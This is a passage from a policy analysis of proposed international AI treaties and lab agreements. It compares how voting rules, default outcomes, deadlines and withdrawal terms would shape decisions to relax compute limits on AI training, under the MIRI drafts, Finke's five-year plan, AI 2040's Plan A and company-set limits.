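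Thirty days is long enough to train a model far above the limit. An Nvidia H100, the chip that both drafts use as their unit, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, a data centre with 100,000 of them could complete about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days, or roughly 130 times the limit. If the council then refused to approve the change, the old limit would return, but the new model would already exist, so a temporary permission is harder to reverse than a temporary restriction.

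It would also change the vote that followed, because some states would have a stronger model and others would want permission to catch up. Cautious states might then see less point in returning to a limit their rivals had already exceeded.

The two-state agreement gives each state a general veto over the technical body, which might let either state stop an urgent change at once. However, the clause on urgent changes mentions the veto only in connection with approval after thirty days. Under the treaty with the 15-member council, the surest remedy is to recall the Director-General, which takes a two-thirds vote. It would be simpler to let the Director-General act alone only to tighten the rules, so that raising the limit would always need the council's prior consent.

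### Five years to agree, or the limits end

Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose *relaxation conditions*, the tests that must be met before the compute limit rises. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could agree to extend the halt by two years or terminate it.

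Since an extension also needs agreement, the limits appear to expire by default. Any party that preferred unrestricted training could get it by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Requiring everyone to agree would therefore have the opposite effect from its effect in the two-state draft, where the halt continues if the members disagree.

The earlier scale for compute limits shows how much this matters. The halt is at 0, unrestricted training is at 10, and each point doubles the permitted compute. Suppose the parties' ideal limits range from 1 to 8, and all of them must agree:

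| If the parties fail to agree | Lowest limit that can pass | Highest limit that can pass | The decisive party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt stays | Just above 0 | Just under 2 (4 times the halt's limit) | The one that wants 1 |
| The limits expire | Just above 6 (64 times) | Just under 10 | The one that wants 8 |

With opinions spread this widely, even the most cautious organisation possible would have to propose a higher limit under Finke's rules than the most eager one could get if the halt continued by default. In this case, the default therefore affects the limit more than the choice of who drafts the conditions.

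Finke wants the parties, rather than the organisation alone, to approve the conditions, so that they are neither too lax nor too strict. But if the parties reject the conditions, there are no limits at all. Eager parties can therefore use a rejection to avoid strict conditions, while cautious parties that reject lax conditions lose even those.

The deadline favours whichever party fears unrestricted training least. That might be the United States, which Finke assumes will still be about seven months ahead of China. But a leading country would be in a weaker position if its government feared losing control of its own systems. The United States would also hold at least one presidential election between signing the agreement and the decision in the fifth year, so a different government might make that decision.

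Developers could give more leverage to states eager to resume training. Finke acknowledges that companies confident the halt will expire could spend its last years preparing to scale up, and that a known end date gives lobbyists a target to plan around. The more chips and plans companies had ready, the more abruptly the race would restart, and the more a cautious government might concede to avoid that.

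The deadline also gives the organisation bargaining power, because it could wait until the last weeks to publish its conditions and leave the parties little time to work out alternatives. The two-year extension lets the parties resist that pressure, but only if they all want to use it. Making the extension automatic unless they agreed otherwise would remove the threat for two years.

Finke also suggests that a chosen subset of the parties might be enough to approve the conditions. If the subset were the United States and China, the council would resemble the one in the MIRI draft, except that disagreement would end the halt. If a simple majority were enough, no single state could force the halt to expire, but the organisation could try to gain votes by revising the package. That strategy needs a last round, which the five-year limit would provide.

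A treaty with a fixed term can be made indefinite or can expire, as two nuclear treaties show. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members, who could extend it by majority decision, extended it indefinitely. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended only if both governments agreed, and it expired after a single five-year extension. The voting rules explain at most part of the difference in outcomes, because the treaties' subjects and politics also differed.

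### Who decides that a condition has been met

Under Finke's plan, the parties would vote on the conditions for raising the compute limit, but the organisation would determine when developers had met them. The limit would then rise in stages. If a condition were vague, much of the decision would be left to the organisation. In some ways it would have more discretion than the seabed authority's expert commission, whose recommendations still go to the Council.

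Finke wants conditions that are easy to verify, though the easiest ones may be poor measures of the danger. One option is to require a period without serious incidents caused by AI systems. But an opponent of a restart could cause incidents on purpose, and a good record with today's models might not carry over to stronger ones. Another option is to ask an expert council for a consensus on whether development is safe. The answer would then depend partly on which experts are chosen and how the question is worded.

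A condition for restarting can also give a state a veto that is not in the voting rule. Scher and colleagues suggest that a restart might wait for a single, internationally monitored AI project. Finke points out that if the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in place by staying out.

States that dislike the outcome can leave, and Finke's four-month notice period would make leaving much easier than the 12-month period in the two drafts. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has completed a frontier data centre, and signatories may need to respond to an outsider that is catching up. But a state that can leave that quickly can also threaten to leave to win a higher limit.

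The drafts that require 12 months' notice make that threat less credible. A departing state would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision, and members could still act against it, by force as a last resort, if it tried to build superintelligence. Under such terms, Japan would have had to give up its whaling ships when it left the whaling commission. It is doubtful that the United States or China would accept this in practice, and Scher and colleagues concede that similar pressure did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

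### The missing exit plan

Finke observes that how a halt would end has received little attention, because early work naturally concentrated on the restrictions. Critics say the MIRI drafts have no exit plan. Scher and colleagues do list some possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, a consensus that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. But they leave the details open, and the council has the power to change the agreement.

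Defenders reply that the drafts create a council that can ease the rules when developers produce convincing evidence of safety, and that its members will know more by then than anyone drafting conditions today. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the drafts contain no detailed test. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the council may never agree, because in the two-state draft one government can keep the halt going whatever the evidence shows.

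The rival proposal from many of these critics is Plan A, the course recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a worldwide pause in new training runs, followed by long negotiations and then a restart in which frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms. The plan's rationale is that a long halt would probably not last, and that restarting early under good conditions is better than restarting later in a chaotic race.

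Plan A therefore has an exit, but it is much less specific than the MIRI drafts about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments could monitor and destroy one another's computing power but gives them no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they reach a deal. More generally, countries in the scenario ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe, with the majority "weighted by bargaining clout".

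One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that open research and states' ability to destroy each other's computing power would be an improvement on the present, even without formal rules. That may be true, but the critic also argued that governments would hesitate to sign without knowing how they would settle disagreements.

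Weighting by clout would also make the result depend on small differences. If the United States had 45 percent of the clout, China 40 percent and everyone else 15 percent, any two of the three could outvote the third, but with 51 percent the United States could decide alone. Governments would therefore have a reason to fight over how to measure clout before they discussed any particular ban.

Plan A also changes the default once training has resumed, letting companies try a new method until governments agree to ban it. The company that moves first therefore decides what governments have to discuss. Under the MIRI agreement, monitored training runs may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each run in writing. If the two governments disagreed about a new method, it would be legal under Plan A but illegal under the MIRI agreement.

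Other terms would bring back the problem of dividing benefits among states. Plan A would limit how fast each country's stock of AI chips and robots could grow. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, predicts that these national limits would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and finds no obvious formula that would suit both the United States and China. Whoever proposed the first formula could have considerable influence, because the two governments would need a starting point.

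*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight above a compute threshold instead of a ban. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company management. Without a halt, states would not need to vote on a restart, but they would still have to decide who writes the audit standards and who may change them.

### Limits that AI companies set together

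AI companies have proposed limits of their own. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that labs agree on capability limits and show adequate safeguards before each increase. Amodei also called for common limits in his September essay.

In such an arrangement, the companies under the limit would also help to set it. If all of them had to agree to raise it, a lab that was behind could hold back the leader by questioning its safeguards. If a majority were enough, several labs ready for the next step could outvote a worried one. An independent evaluator could judge the safeguards instead, but would have much the same power as the organisation in Finke's plan.

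Unless governments made the limits binding, each lab would by default follow its own policy after a serious disagreement. The lab most willing to go ahead alone would then have the strongest position, as would the state most eager to resume training when Finke's five-year deadline approaches.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But a model can become more capable without getting much better at predicting text, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results.

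A limit on perplexity would restrict a lab less if its progress came mainly from reinforcement learning. Two labs that supported the same pace of development could therefore disagree about what to measure, because each would prefer a measure that left its own methods unrestricted. Whoever chose the measure would influence which lab had to stop first, even if all the labs later voted on the limit.
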